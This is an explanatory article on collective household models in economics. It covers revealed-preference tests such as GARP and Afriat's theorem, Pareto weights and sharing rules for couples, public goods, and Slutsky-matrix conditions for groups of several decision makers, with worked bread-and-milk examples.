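# Collective household models and revealed-preference tests for choices made by several decision makers

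## How choices are tested against a single utility function

Collective household models are economic models of groups, usually couples, in which each member has their own preferences and the members together reach an outcome where no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Revealed-preference tests check whether a record of prices and purchases fits such a model, without assuming a particular formula for the preferences. They build on Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal that a buyer's choices carry information about the buyer's preferences. Economists typically know what a household bought and what it paid, but much less about what each member wanted. This raises the question of whether purchases alone can show if one person or several made the decisions. The test for a single decision maker comes first because the tests for several people reuse its parts.

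### Prices, bundles and revealed preference

Suppose a household buys only bread and milk. A price vector lists the price of each good, and a bundle lists the quantity of each. An observation pairs one price vector, p, with the bundle, x, that the household chose at those prices. The cost of the bundle, p·x, is the sum of each good's price times its quantity. The household's budget is the amount it spends, and a bundle is affordable if it costs no more than this.

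A utility function assigns a number to each bundle, with higher numbers for bundles the buyer likes better. It rationalizes a record if, at every observation, no affordable bundle has a higher number than the chosen one. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a function giving every bundle the same number rationalizes any record, so this definition alone rules nothing out. Economists therefore add a mild condition, local non-satiation, under which every bundle has another very close to it that the buyer likes better, so the buyer always spends the whole budget.

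The table gives one first week and two versions of the second, with prices in euros.

| | Price of bread | Price of milk | Loaves | Litres | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Week 2, version A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Week 2, version B | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

A chosen bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the other cost no more at the prices the buyer faced, because the buyer could have afforded either. If the other bundle cost strictly less, the preference is strict, since the buyer could have bought it and used the remaining money to improve on it.

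In version A, the week 2 bundle would have cost 5 + 20 = 25 euros at week 1 prices, more than the household could afford that week. In week 2, the household could have afforded the week 1 bundle, which would have cost 12 + 7 = 19 euros. Its choice therefore reveals a preference for the second bundle over the first, and nothing in the record contradicts this preference.

Version B fails the test because its choices imply that each bundle is strictly better than the other, which is impossible under any utility function. The second bundle would have cost 8 + 8 = 16 euros in week 1, so the household revealed a strict preference for the first bundle by choosing it instead. In week 2 the first bundle would have cost 19 euros, but the household chose the second, which revealed the opposite strict preference.

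A contradiction can also involve three or more choices. Suppose someone buys a kilo of tea for 2 euros when coffee costs 1 and cocoa 3, then a kilo of coffee for 2 when cocoa costs 1 and tea 3, then a kilo of cocoa for 2 when tea costs 1 and coffee 3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they rank tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea. To detect such cases, economists extend the direct relation to its transitive closure, in which one bundle is revealed preferred to another if a chain of direct comparisons of any length leads from the first to the second.

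The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out every contradiction of this type. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008) state it as three rules in *An Afriat Theorem for the Collective Model of Household Consumption*. The first two define the direct revealed preference relation and its transitive closure. The third requires that if bundle s is revealed preferred to bundle t, then bundle t must not cost more than bundle s at the prices of observation t. With only two goods, chains of comparisons add nothing, so comparing the observations in pairs is enough.

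The inference from a GARP violation to a failure of utility maximization assumes that the buyer can put any money saved to use. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which the buyer can't. A buyer takes one unit of the first good when the prices are 3 and 2 euros, and later one unit of the second good when the prices are 2 and 3. These choices violate GARP. But if the shop sells only whole units, a buyer who cares only about the number of units would be content with both choices, because the euro saved by choosing the cheaper good buys nothing. The exception disappears if the buyer can spend that euro on a divisible good, even one outside the record.

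### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a locally non-satiated utility function will satisfy GARP. The surprise is that the converse holds too. The economist Sydney Afriat established it in work that first circulated as a discussion paper, Afriat (1964), *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, and that appeared in a journal three years later. For a finite record of purchases, the theorem makes four statements equivalent:

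1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are a number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each observation t such that, for every pair of observations s and t, Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
4. A continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the record.

A utility function is concave if the utility of a weighted average of two bundles is always at least as high as the same weighted average of their utilities. Such a function represents a taste for variety.

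The formulas in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) interprets Uₜ as the buyer's utility at observation t and λₜ as the marginal utility of income there, meaning the extra utility from one more euro. Each inequality limits how high one utility level can be. If bundle s costs 5 euros more at observation t's prices than the bundle bought then, its utility can be higher by at most 5λₜ. If it costs 5 euros less, its utility must be lower by at least 5λₜ. The inequalities follow because a concave function never rises above its tangent and, at a best choice, the slope of utility in each good equals that good's price times λₜ.

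For version A, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ + 5λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. They hold when U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. For version B, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 4λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −4λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible when both λ's are positive.

A solution also gives a utility function. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) show in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* how to construct one in which the utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all observations t. In version A, the utility of b loaves and m litres is the smaller of b + 2m − 20 and 2b + m − 19. Bundles affordable in week 1 have a utility of at most 0, and those affordable in week 2 have a utility of at most 1. The bundles the household bought in those weeks have utilities of exactly 0 and 1.

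Fostel and colleagues caution against treating this function as the buyer's true preferences, and a small change to the example shows why. If the household had bought ten loaves and five litres in week 1, and five loaves and ten litres in week 2, each bundle would have cost 25 euros at the other week's prices, so neither would be revealed preferred to the other. The inequalities would then have some solutions with U₁ above U₂ and others with U₂ above U₁, so utility functions that rank the two bundles in opposite orders would both rationalize the purchases.

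A finite set of purchases from linear budgets cannot show that a utility function is not concave, because the purchases leave much of its shape between the observed points undetermined. The function constructed from the data is the minimum of several linear functions, one for each observation, and such a minimum is always concave. So whenever any locally non-satiated function fits the data, a concave one does too. This result depends on the data being finite and the budgets being linear. Dziewulski and colleagues report that some infinite data sets satisfy GARP although no increasing, concave function rationalizes them, and that concavity also becomes testable when prices are non-linear, for instance when the price per unit depends on the quantity bought.

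### Running the test, and measuring a near miss

Checking GARP by listing every possible cycle is impractical for a long record, since the number of cycles grows exponentially. The economist Hal Varian found a faster method. A computer first records in a table which bundles are directly revealed preferred to which others. It then runs Warshall's algorithm, which takes each observation k in turn and, for every pair i and j, marks i as revealed preferred to j if i is marked as revealed preferred to k and k to j. The completed table holds the full transitive closure, and a last pass checks it for any pair that violates GARP. The work grows with the cube of the number of observations, so a hundred observations take on the order of a million elementary steps, a trivial amount for a modern computer.

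The alternative is to solve the Afriat inequalities by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear inequalities at once. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, counts about N² inequalities in 2N unknowns. Linear programming does not handle strict inequalities like λₜ > 0. But multiplying a solution by a positive constant gives another solution, so one can require every λₜ to be at least 1 without changing whether a solution exists. This method is slower, but it also produces the utility function.

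Both methods return only a yes or a no, but real buyers make small mistakes. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index allows for these mistakes. It uses a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a chosen bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. Lowering e discards the narrowest comparisons first. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the record satisfies GARP, and a search by repeated halving finds it. In version B, the comparison made in week 1 counts as long as e is at least 16/20 = 0.80, and the comparison in week 2 counts as long as e is at least 19/20 = 0.95. Below 0.95 the second comparison no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.95. This is usually interpreted to mean that the buyer wasted about 5 percent of the budget.

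In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) applied this approach to 38 long-term patients at the Central Islip State Hospital in New York, who worked for tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy, milk and clothes. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of groups of goods, changing relative prices by a factor of four. Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP exactly. Of the other nine, eight had an index between 0.91 and 0.99, and one had 0.81. Varian concluded that the patients came very close to maximizing utility. That seems fair for these data, though the threshold for "close" is a convention, and Varian proposed 95 percent "perhaps for sentimental reasons". Because the index reduces a patient's whole record to one number, it also gives little indication of which weeks' choices violated GARP.

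### When the buyer is a couple

These tests can be applied to a household as well as to a single buyer. For a household, they test the unitary model, the hypothesis that the group chooses as if it maximized one fixed utility function. Economists suggested that a family might do so either because its members agree on what they want or because one dominant member decides.

Version B shows how a couple can fail the test without either person making a mistake. Suppose Ana wants only bread and Ben wants only milk. In week 1, Ana gets the six loaves and Ben gets the seven litres. This uses the whole budget, so one more loaf for Ana would mean half a litre less for Ben. The outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no affordable alternative makes one member better off without making another worse off. If Ben had one of the loaves, the outcome would be inefficient, because he could give it to Ana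 at no loss to himself. Efficiency does not imply fairness, since spending all 20 euros on bread for Ana would also be Pareto efficient.

In week 2 of version B, Ana gets eight loaves and Ben gets four litres, which is again efficient. Although each of them has stable preferences, the couple's combined purchases violate GARP because the division of money between them changed. Ana's bread took 6 of the 20 euros in the first week and 16 in the second.

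GARP tests whether choices fit one stable utility function, so the number of decision makers affects the result only indirectly. A violation does not prove that several people made the choices, because a single person whose tastes shifted between the weeks, or who shopped carelessly, could have left the same record. Nor does a pass show that only one person was choosing. Version A satisfies GARP, but it also fits Ana and Ben, with 6 euros for bread in the first week and 10 in the second.

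The best-known evidence against the unitary model for actual couples comes from who receives income rather than from prices. If a household maximizes one utility function, its members in effect pool their incomes. Only the total sets the budget, so moving 10 euros from the husband to the wife should not change what the household buys. Paying a benefit to mothers would then help children no more than paying it to fathers. This is hard to test because each spouse's earnings are related to the choices under study. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, avoided this problem by studying a British reform of the late 1970s that gave wives a sizeable child allowance. Spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing at the time of the change. That is hard to reconcile with pooling, although a before-and-after comparison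 cannot by itself rule out the effects of other changes in the same years. Doepke and Tertilt cite other studies in which payments to wives raised spending on children more than payments to husbands did, but they consider it unsettled which theory of the family explains the pattern. Household data have also often failed the unitary model's restrictions on prices and quantities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand credit these rejections with turning economists toward models that give each member separate preferences, including Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model.

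## Chiappori's model of a household with several decision makers

Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the collective model while studying how couples divide their time between paid work and leisure. In *Rational Household Labor Supply* (1988), he gave each of the two members their own utility function, in place of a single one for the household, and assumed that they always reach a Pareto-efficient decision. His model has three goods: each member's leisure and the couple's total consumption. This matches the data economists usually have, which show how many hours each spouse works and how much the couple consumes, but not who consumes what. Even with so little information, Chiappori derived conditions that a couple's working hours could violate. Patricia Apps and Ray Rees published a similar approach in 1988, and Chiappori developed his own further in 1992.

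In the early 1980s, other economists had modeled couples as bargainers, specifying how the partners bargain and what happens if they fail to agree. Chiappori specified neither and assumed only that the outcome is efficient.

### Why assume efficiency?

Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, defend the assumption on the grounds that partners know each other's tastes, see most of what the other does, and deal with each other every day. A couple will probably notice a change that would make both partners better off, and trust, social norms or the prospect of future retaliation can hold them to an agreement. The argument is weaker for decisions that a couple makes only once, such as moving to another city.

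Members of an efficient household can still disagree about what to buy. For example, Ana may want only bread and Ben only milk. They might settle how much of each to buy by haggling, custom or a marriage contract, and the collective model covers all of these methods as long as the outcome is efficient.

Because the model is so general, it allows a continuum of efficient outcomes. To predict what a couple will do next, Browning and colleagues therefore also assume stability, meaning that a household facing the same circumstances again decides in the same way. Models of a single buyer need a similar assumption, since nobody could predict the purchases of a person whose tastes changed at random.

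### The weighted sum

Let y be the couple's total spending, p the price vector, and x_A and x_B the bundles that Ana and Ben consume. Suppose for now that each cares only about their own bundle, with utility functions u_A and u_B.

One way to find an efficient outcome is to guarantee Ana a certain level of utility and then make Ben as well off as the budget allows. Raising Ana's guaranteed level traces out the Pareto frontier, the curve of utility pairs that the couple cannot improve on for both members. If the utility functions are strictly concave, the frontier bulges outward. Its slope at each point is the rate at which Ben's utility must fall as Ana's rises.

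Now give Ana's utility a weight μ between 0 and 1, give Ben's the weight 1 − μ, and choose μ so that μ/(1 − μ) equals that rate. Because the frontier bulges outward, no other affordable outcome has a higher weighted sum of utilities. An efficient couple therefore behaves as if it solved this problem:

maximize μ·u_A(x_A) + (1 − μ)·u_B(x_B), subject to p·(x_A + x_B) ≤ y.

μ is Ana's Pareto weight. The couple does whatever Ana wants if μ is 1 and whatever Ben wants if it is 0. Between these values, a higher μ moves the couple along the frontier toward outcomes Ana prefers, so economists interpret it as her bargaining power. Browning and colleagues stress that no one believes couples write down and solve such a problem.

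The weight's value depends on the units in which the economist measures utility. Doubling all of Ana's utility numbers doesn't change her tastes, but the ratio of her weight to Ben's must then halve for the household to choose the same outcome. A weight of 0.6 therefore means little by itself, but changes in the weight are informative as long as the utility functions stay fixed.

### What can change the weight

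The weight may depend on prices p, total spending y and other variables z, so economists write it as μ(p, y, z). *Collective household welfare and intra-household inequality* (Chavas, Menon and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons why prices and income might affect the weight. They affect how well each member could live outside the household, and they can measure how much each member contributes to its resources. A wage, for example, is the price of an hour of leisure. If Ana's wage rises, she could support herself more easily alone, which may strengthen her position in the household.

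The z stands for distribution factors, variables that affect the members' bargaining power but neither their preferences nor the budget. Examples include divorce law and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market, because both influence what would happen if the couple separated. The couple's total income determines what they can afford, whereas Ana's fraction of a given total can matter only through her weight. The collective model can therefore account for the effect of the British child allowance that Lundberg and colleagues studied, because paying it to wives could raise their weight.

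A distribution factor is easier to interpret than a price. A rise in the price of bread shifts the frontier and may also change the weight, so Ana could gain power and still end up worse off. A new divorce law only moves the couple along the frontier, so if it raises Ana's weight, her utility rises and Ben's falls.

The weight μ also connects the collective model to the unitary one. The household's utility from a bundle x can be defined as the highest weighted sum of the members' utilities over all ways of dividing x between them. If μ is constant, this utility function is fixed, and the couple's purchases satisfy GARP, as a single consistent buyer's would. If μ changes with prices or a distribution factor, the utility function changes too, and the couple's purchases need not fit any single function.

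### How bargaining models differ

A bargaining model also specifies how the couple picks its point on the frontier. The most common version uses the solution John Nash proposed in the early 1950s. Each member has a threat point, the utility they would get if the two failed to agree. The couple chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over these threat points, (u_A − T_A)(u_B − T_B).

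Suppose the couple has 100 euros to divide and each member's utility equals the money they get. If Ana would have 20 euros without an agreement and Ben 40, cooperation creates a surplus of 40 euros. The product of their gains is largest when they split the surplus equally, so Ana gets 40 euros and Ben 60. If a more generous benefit for single people raised Ana's threat point to 30 euros, the surplus would be 30 euros and she would get 45. The benefit is a distribution factor because it changes how they divide the money without changing their budget while they stay together.

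Nash's solution is efficient, so it is a special case of the collective model. The extra structure adds very little unless the economist can say what the threat points are, because any efficient outcome is the Nash solution for some choice of threat points, a result by Chiappori and Olivier Donni that Browning and colleagues cite. Any content it adds therefore comes from assumptions about what happens when the partners disagree. Divorce is a plausible assumption in a study of divorce law, but, as Browning and colleagues remark, a couple is unlikely to threaten divorce over who walks the dog. In other models the partners stay married but stop cooperating, and each either pays for shared goods without regard to the other or does only the tasks that custom assigns to them. Economists rarely have the data to test these assumptions independently. Some predictions need fewer assumptions. Under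 any bargaining procedure, anything that improves only Ana's threat point should raise her weight.

A couple that bargains can still behave like a single decision maker. If both threat points are fixed numbers, the Nash product is a fixed function of the two utilities, so a couple that maximizes it satisfies the unitary model. Paul Samuelson described a similar case in 1956, in which a family continually redistributes income among its members to maximize one agreed welfare function. The Pareto weights in such a family can vary from one budget to the next, but only in the way this function requires.

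### Dividing the money first

When every good is private, meaning that what one member consumes the other cannot, an efficient decision can be described in two steps. The members first divide total spending y, with ρ euros going to Ana and y − ρ to Ben. Each then uses their share to buy the bundle they like best. The sharing rule gives ρ as a function of prices, total spending and distribution factors.

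This form is equivalent to efficiency. To see that efficiency implies it, take any efficient outcome and let ρ be the cost of Ana's bundle. If she preferred another bundle that cost no more than ρ, the couple could switch to it and make her better off without changing Ben's consumption, so the original outcome would not be efficient. Her bundle must therefore be the best she can buy for ρ, and the same argument applies to Ben.

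For the converse, suppose the couple divides the money in any way and each member spends their part as they like. If some other outcome made Ana better off and Ben no worse off, Ana's new bundle would have to cost more than ρ, or she would have bought it already. Ben's would have to cost at least y − ρ, because otherwise he could have bought it and used the leftover money to do better still. Together the bundles would cost more than y, so the couple could not afford them.

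The couple therefore bargains only over how to divide the money, and efficiency concerns only how they spend it afterwards. This applies even if they don't pay out allowances. Ben may do all the shopping, as long as the result is the same as if each had spent their own share.

At given prices and total spending, a higher Pareto weight for Ana goes with a larger share of the money. Shares are easier to interpret than weights because they are in euros and do not depend on the units of utility. Chavas and colleagues write a member's fraction of the budget as their Pareto weight times a factor that measures how much utility extra income would bring them, relative to the household as a whole. In the example that follows, this factor is 1, so the weight equals the budget fraction.

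### When a couple looks like one person

Suppose now that, whatever the prices, Ana spends 90 percent of her money on bread and 10 percent on milk, and Ben does the reverse. Cobb-Douglas utility functions lead to such fixed percentages. Ana's is 0.9 times the logarithm of her bread plus 0.1 times the logarithm of her milk, and Ben's swaps the two weights. The couple spends 100 euros each week. In week 1 a loaf costs 2 euros and a litre of milk 1 euro, and in week 2 a loaf costs 1 euro and a litre of milk 2 euros.

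If each member gets 50 euros in week 1, Ana spends 45 euros on bread and Ben spends 5, so together they buy 25 loaves. They spend the other 50 euros on 50 litres of milk. The table gives this case and three others.

| Ana's share, week 1 → week 2 | Week 1: loaves, litres | Week 2: loaves, litres | Cost of each bundle at the other week's prices | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 25, 50 | 50, 25 | 125 | holds |
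| 90% → 10% | 41, 18 | 18, 41 | 77 | fails |
| 70% → 30% | 33, 34 | 34, 33 | 101 | holds |
| 10% → 90% | 9, 82 | 82, 9 | 173 | holds |

With equal shares in both weeks, the couple could not have afforded either week's bundle in the other week, so its choices are consistent with a single utility function. The couple spends half its budget on each good at both sets of prices, as would one person whose utility is the number of loaves times the number of litres.

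If Ana's share falls from 90 to 10 percent, each week's bundle would have cost only 77 euros in the other week. The couple's choices therefore violate GARP by a wide margin. Afriat's efficiency index is 0.77, which would normally suggest that the buyer wasted 23 percent of the budget, but this couple wasted nothing.

An efficient couple with stable tastes can violate GARP only if its Pareto weights change, but a change does not guarantee a violation. At these prices, a violation requires Ana's share to be above about 71 percent in week 1 and below about 29 percent in week 2, so a fall from 70 to 30 percent goes undetected. Even a large shift in the other direction goes undetected. When Ana's share rises from 10 to 90 percent, she gains control of the money just as bread becomes cheap, and the couple's purchases look like those of one person who responds strongly to prices. If both members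 spent an extra euro in the same way, no shift would be visible, because moving euros between them would leave the couple's total purchases unchanged.

Constant income shares are not always equivalent to constant Pareto weights, but the two coincide when utilities are Cobb-Douglas, as Ana's and Ben's are. Their example contradicts Browning and colleagues' statement that a fixed division, such as 60 percent for one member and 40 percent for the other, can never be consistent with maximizing one family welfare function. Edmund Eisenberg gave a more general condition in *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1961). If everyone's money income is fixed and everyone's utility function is homogeneous, total demand fits one utility function. Homogeneity implies that a richer person buys the same mix of goods as a poorer one with the same tastes. Without it, the combined choices of people with fixed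 incomes can violate revealed preference, even if each person's choices are consistent.

### Members who care about each other

So far, Ana and Ben have been egoistic, meaning that each values only their own consumption. The two-step form also covers what economists call caring. If Ana is caring, she values Ben's satisfaction but accepts his judgement of what satisfies him. Her utility might be u_A + δ_A·u_B, where δ_A, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares.

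Any outcome that is efficient for a caring couple is also efficient for an egoistic couple with the same tastes. If it were not, some alternative would improve one member's own satisfaction without reducing the other's, and both members of a caring couple would prefer it. The converse fails for very unequal outcomes. If Ana has almost nothing, Ben may prefer to give her some of his money, which would make the original division inefficient for them.

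Caring therefore narrows the range of possible shares. Suppose each member gives the other's satisfaction half the weight of their own. Even if Ben decided everything, he would maximize u_B + 0.5·u_A, which gives Ana's satisfaction one third of the total weight. With the Cobb-Douglas utilities above, her share would stay between 33 and 67 percent however much power shifted. Since the violation in the example requires shares beyond 71 and 29 percent, this couple would always pass GARP at those prices, and the test would not detect a change of power between them.

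Caring preferences do not include a direct objection to what the other member consumes. If Ben's smoking bothers Ana, his cigarettes impose an externality on her, and he will usually smoke too much if he can spend his share as he pleases. With goods that both members share, separate spending will usually lead them to buy too little.

### Shared goods and personalized prices

Heating warms both partners, which makes it a public good within the household. Suppose Ana and Ben have 60 euros each, a unit of heating costs 1 euro, and each member's utility is the amount of heating times their own private spending. If each decides alone how much to contribute, each pays 20 euros. They then have 40 units of heating and 40 euros each for private goods, which gives each a utility of 1,600. If each had paid 30 euros, they would have had 60 units of heating and 30 euros each for private goods, which would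 have given each a utility of 1,800. Both pay too little when deciding alone because each ignores the benefit to the other.

Personalized prices, also called Lindahl prices after the economist Erik Lindahl, restore the two-step form. Members all consume the same quantity of the shared good, but each faces their own price for it, and the two prices add up to the market price. If Ana and Ben each face a price of 50 cents for a unit of heating, each will want to spend 30 of their 60 euros on it and so will choose 60 units, which is the efficient amount. With private goods, by contrast, members pay the same price and choose different quantities.

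The same method works for externalities. Suppose Ben smokes, a packet of cigarettes costs 8 euros, and Ana would pay 3 euros to avoid the smoke. Her personalized price is then −3 euros and Ben's is 11 euros, so he takes her discomfort into account.

These prices are hard to find because a member's price for a shared good equals the amount they would be willing to pay for a little more of it, which neither shops nor spending surveys record. Browning and colleagues note that computing the prices is essentially as difficult as finding the efficient outcome. They also describe an alternative in which the couple first decides how much to spend on shared goods and then divides the rest for private spending. Every efficient outcome also fits this description, but most such divisions are inefficient because the amount of shared goods has to suit the division.

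Shared goods also make it harder to say who gets more. Chiappori and Meghir (2014), in *Intrahousehold Inequality*, give an example in which the wife puts two thirds of the weight in her utility on the public good and the husband one third, with equal Pareto weights. With a budget of 120 euros, the couple spends 60 on the public good, 20 on her private consumption and 40 on his. He gets twice as much as she does if only private spending is counted. But her personalized price for the public good is two thirds of the market price and his is one third, so her part of it counts as 40 euros and his as 20. Including private consumption, each gets 60 euros.

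Chiappori and Meghir do not think equal shares are enough to show how well off each member is, because the wife faces a higher price for the good she values most. They prefer to calculate how much money each member would need to be equally well off living alone and paying the full price of the public good. She would need about 79 euros and he would need about 87. These amounts add up to more than 120 because living together saves money.

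### What working hours reveal about the sharing rule

Economists rarely observe how couples divide their money, so they try to infer it. In the version of the model with only private consumption, Ana and Ben each choose between leisure and consumption, and ρ is now Ana's part of the couple's non-labour income, such as interest or benefits. It can be negative if she gives Ben some of her wages. Ana's working hours depend only on her own wage and ρ. Ben's wage, the couple's non-labour income and any distribution factor can affect her hours only by changing ρ.

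This restriction makes changes in ρ measurable. Suppose a new divorce law increases Ana's leisure as much as an extra 50 euros of household non-labour income would, and reduces Ben's as much as a loss of 75 euros would. Let s be the fraction of each extra euro that goes to Ana, and t the number of euros that the law moves from Ben to her. Ana's response implies that t = 50s, and Ben's that t = 75(1 − s), so s = 0.6 and t = 30. An economist could conclude, without observing any transfer between them, that Ana gets 60 cents of each extra euro and that the law moves 30 euros from Ben to her.

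Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix developed this use of distribution factors in *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply* (2002), where the factors are the ratio of men to women and divorce rules. Wages can be used in a similar way, since Ben's wage affects Ana's hours only through her share. The model also helps explain how married people respond to their own wages. If Ana passes part of a raise on to Ben, her share of the other income falls, and she will increase her hours more than a single woman with the same tastes would.

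Labour supply identifies the sharing rule ρ only up to a constant. Suppose that in every situation Ana actually gets 10 euros less than the economist thinks, and Ben 10 euros more. Suppose also that Ana values any amount of consumption as the economist thinks she would value an amount 10 euros larger. She will then work the hours the economist expects and consume 10 euros less. If Ben's tastes differ from the economist's estimate in the opposite way, he will also work the expected hours and consume 10 euros more. The couple's hours and total consumption are the same in both cases, so the economist cannot tell the cases apart from the data. The economist can learn that a law moved 30 euros to Ana, but not whether her share rose from 20 to 50 or from 60 to 90.

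This hardly matters for judging whether a reform makes Ana better or worse off, because Chiappori and Meghir show that all the versions that fit the data agree on that. But an economist who wants to know whether she is poor, or how unequal the couple is, needs the level. Economists can narrow it down by using the fact that nobody can consume a negative amount, which rules out large constants. This information comes mostly from households with very low spending, and Chiappori and Meghir advise caution in applying it to others. Revealed-preference methods use such restrictions to put bounds on each member's share. Observing who consumes each good would reveal the level directly. Natalia Radtchenko obtained the level by assuming that both partners reach the same utility, and drew additional information from Russian survey answers about how people viewed their own situation.

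Work done at home is also difficult to model, because no one records how much care or cooking a couple produces. Gauthier (2024), in *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children*, explains that economists have usually assumed constant returns to scale, so that doubling all the time and money spent on children would double their welfare. Even then, they could recover the sharing rule only up to an unknown function of wages. Using data on Dutch couples, Gauthier estimated that doubling these inputs raises children's welfare by about 35 percent, which casts doubt on the assumption.

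All of these methods require the balance of power to vary. If the Pareto weights are constant, the couple maximizes one fixed utility function, and many pairs of individual preferences would produce the same purchases. The unitary model was for decades the standard tool for studying households, yet it is one of the few cases in which economists cannot recover the members' welfare from what the household buys, which Chiappori and Meghir call a paradox. *Individual Level Inequality* (2026), a survey, groups the current methods into three types: those that study how demand responds to small changes, those based on revealed preference, and those that assume some similarity between people's preferences. It reports that a sizable part of overall inequality arises within households, and that poverty rates for individuals often differ sharply from those calculated for whole households.

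## Tests based on how demand responds to prices and bargaining power

The tests of a single utility function described so far compare a household's purchases directly. Economists can also estimate a demand function, a formula for how much of each good a household buys at given prices and total spending, and examine how these quantities change when a price changes slightly. A single utility function restricts these changes tightly, while the collective model restricts them less, by an amount that depends on the number of household members.

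### Compensated price responses

When bread becomes dearer, a household buys less of it for two reasons. Bread now costs more relative to other goods, and the household's money buys less overall. To isolate the first effect, economists calculate what the household would do if it also received just enough extra money to afford its old bundle. For a household that buys 40 loaves, a price rise of one cent calls for 40 cents of compensation. The compensated response of good i to the price of good j is

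sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ · ∂xᵢ/∂y,

where the first term is the ordinary response to the price and the second is the effect of the compensation. The Slutsky matrix is the table of all these responses, with a row for each good and a column for each price.

If the household maximizes one utility function, this matrix is symmetric. A one-cent rise in the price of milk, with compensation, changes the number of loaves by exactly as much as a one-cent rise in the price of bread changes the litres of milk. This follows from the minimum cost of reaching a given level of utility. If the cheapest way to reach it includes 40 loaves, a one-cent rise in the bread price adds 40 cents to the minimum cost, because the savings from switching to other goods are negligible for so small a change. The number of loaves is therefore the derivative of the minimum cost with respect to the bread price. The response of loaves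 to the milk price and the response of milk to the bread price are both second derivatives of this cost, and they are equal because the order of differentiation does not matter.

The matrix is also negative semidefinite, which means that if each small price change is multiplied by the compensated change in the quantity of that good, the sum of the products is never positive. Suppose bundle h is the cheapest way to reach a given utility at prices p, and h′ is the cheapest way to reach the same utility at prices p′. Then p·h ≤ p·h′ and p′·h′ ≤ p′·h, and adding the two inequalities gives (p′ − p)·(h′ − h) ≤ 0. If only one price rises, a compensated household therefore never buys more of that good.

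Conversely, if a household's demand function is smooth and its matrix has these two properties, the household behaves as if it maximized one utility function, provided that it spends its whole budget and that doubling all prices and the budget leaves its purchases unchanged. Afriat's theorem has a similar converse.

### What a second member adds

In an efficient couple, prices also affect purchases by changing the Pareto weight μ. With μ fixed, the couple maximizes one utility function, so its compensated responses form a symmetric, negative semidefinite matrix Σ with entries σᵢⱼ. But an economist cannot hold μ fixed, and observes

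sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + aᵢ · bⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the change in the couple's purchases of good i per unit increase in Ana's weight, and bⱼ is the change in her weight per unit compensated increase in the price of good j. The products aᵢbⱼ form a matrix of rank one, which means every column is a multiple of the same list of numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), Browning and Chiappori derived this condition from efficiency alone.

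Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 euros to spend on bread, milk and cheese, each of which costs 1 euro per unit. Each starts with half the budget. Ana spends 60 percent of her share on bread and 20 percent on each of milk and cheese. Ben spends 20 percent of his on bread and 40 percent on each of the others. Living alone would be harder for Ana if bread cost more, so suppose that a compensated one-cent rise in its price moves 10 cents of the budget from her to Ben. Suppose also that the same rise in the price of milk moves 10 cents from Ben to Ana, and that the price of cheese doesn't affect their shares. The table gives the change in purchases in hundredths of a unit. Where there are two numbers, the first is the response at fixed shares and the second is the effect of the shift in power.

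| Change in purchases of | Bread price up 1 cent | Milk price up 1 cent | Cheese price up 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | −24 − 4 = −28 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 12 |
| Milk | 12 + 2 = 14 | −21 − 2 = −23 | 9 |
| Cheese | 12 + 2 = 14 | 9 − 2 = 7 | −21 |

The total responses are not symmetric, although the responses at fixed shares are. Milk purchases rise by 14 when the price of bread rises, while bread purchases rise by 16 when the price of milk rises, so no single utility function could produce these totals. The effects of the shift in power are −4, 2 and 2 in the bread column and 4, −2 and −2 in the milk column. Any price change that shifts the balance of power between Ana and Ben can only move them one way or the other along the Pareto frontier, so the shift always changes their purchases in the same proportions.

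### More members, and enough goods

A group of K members has K − 1 independent weights, because only the members' relative weights matter. Each weight adds a matrix of rank one to the group's Slutsky matrix, so the Slutsky matrix of an efficient group is the sum of a symmetric, negative semidefinite matrix and a matrix of rank at most K − 1. This condition is weaker for larger groups. If there are at least as many members as goods, every Slutsky matrix satisfies it, because the rank of a Slutsky matrix is always lower than the number of goods.

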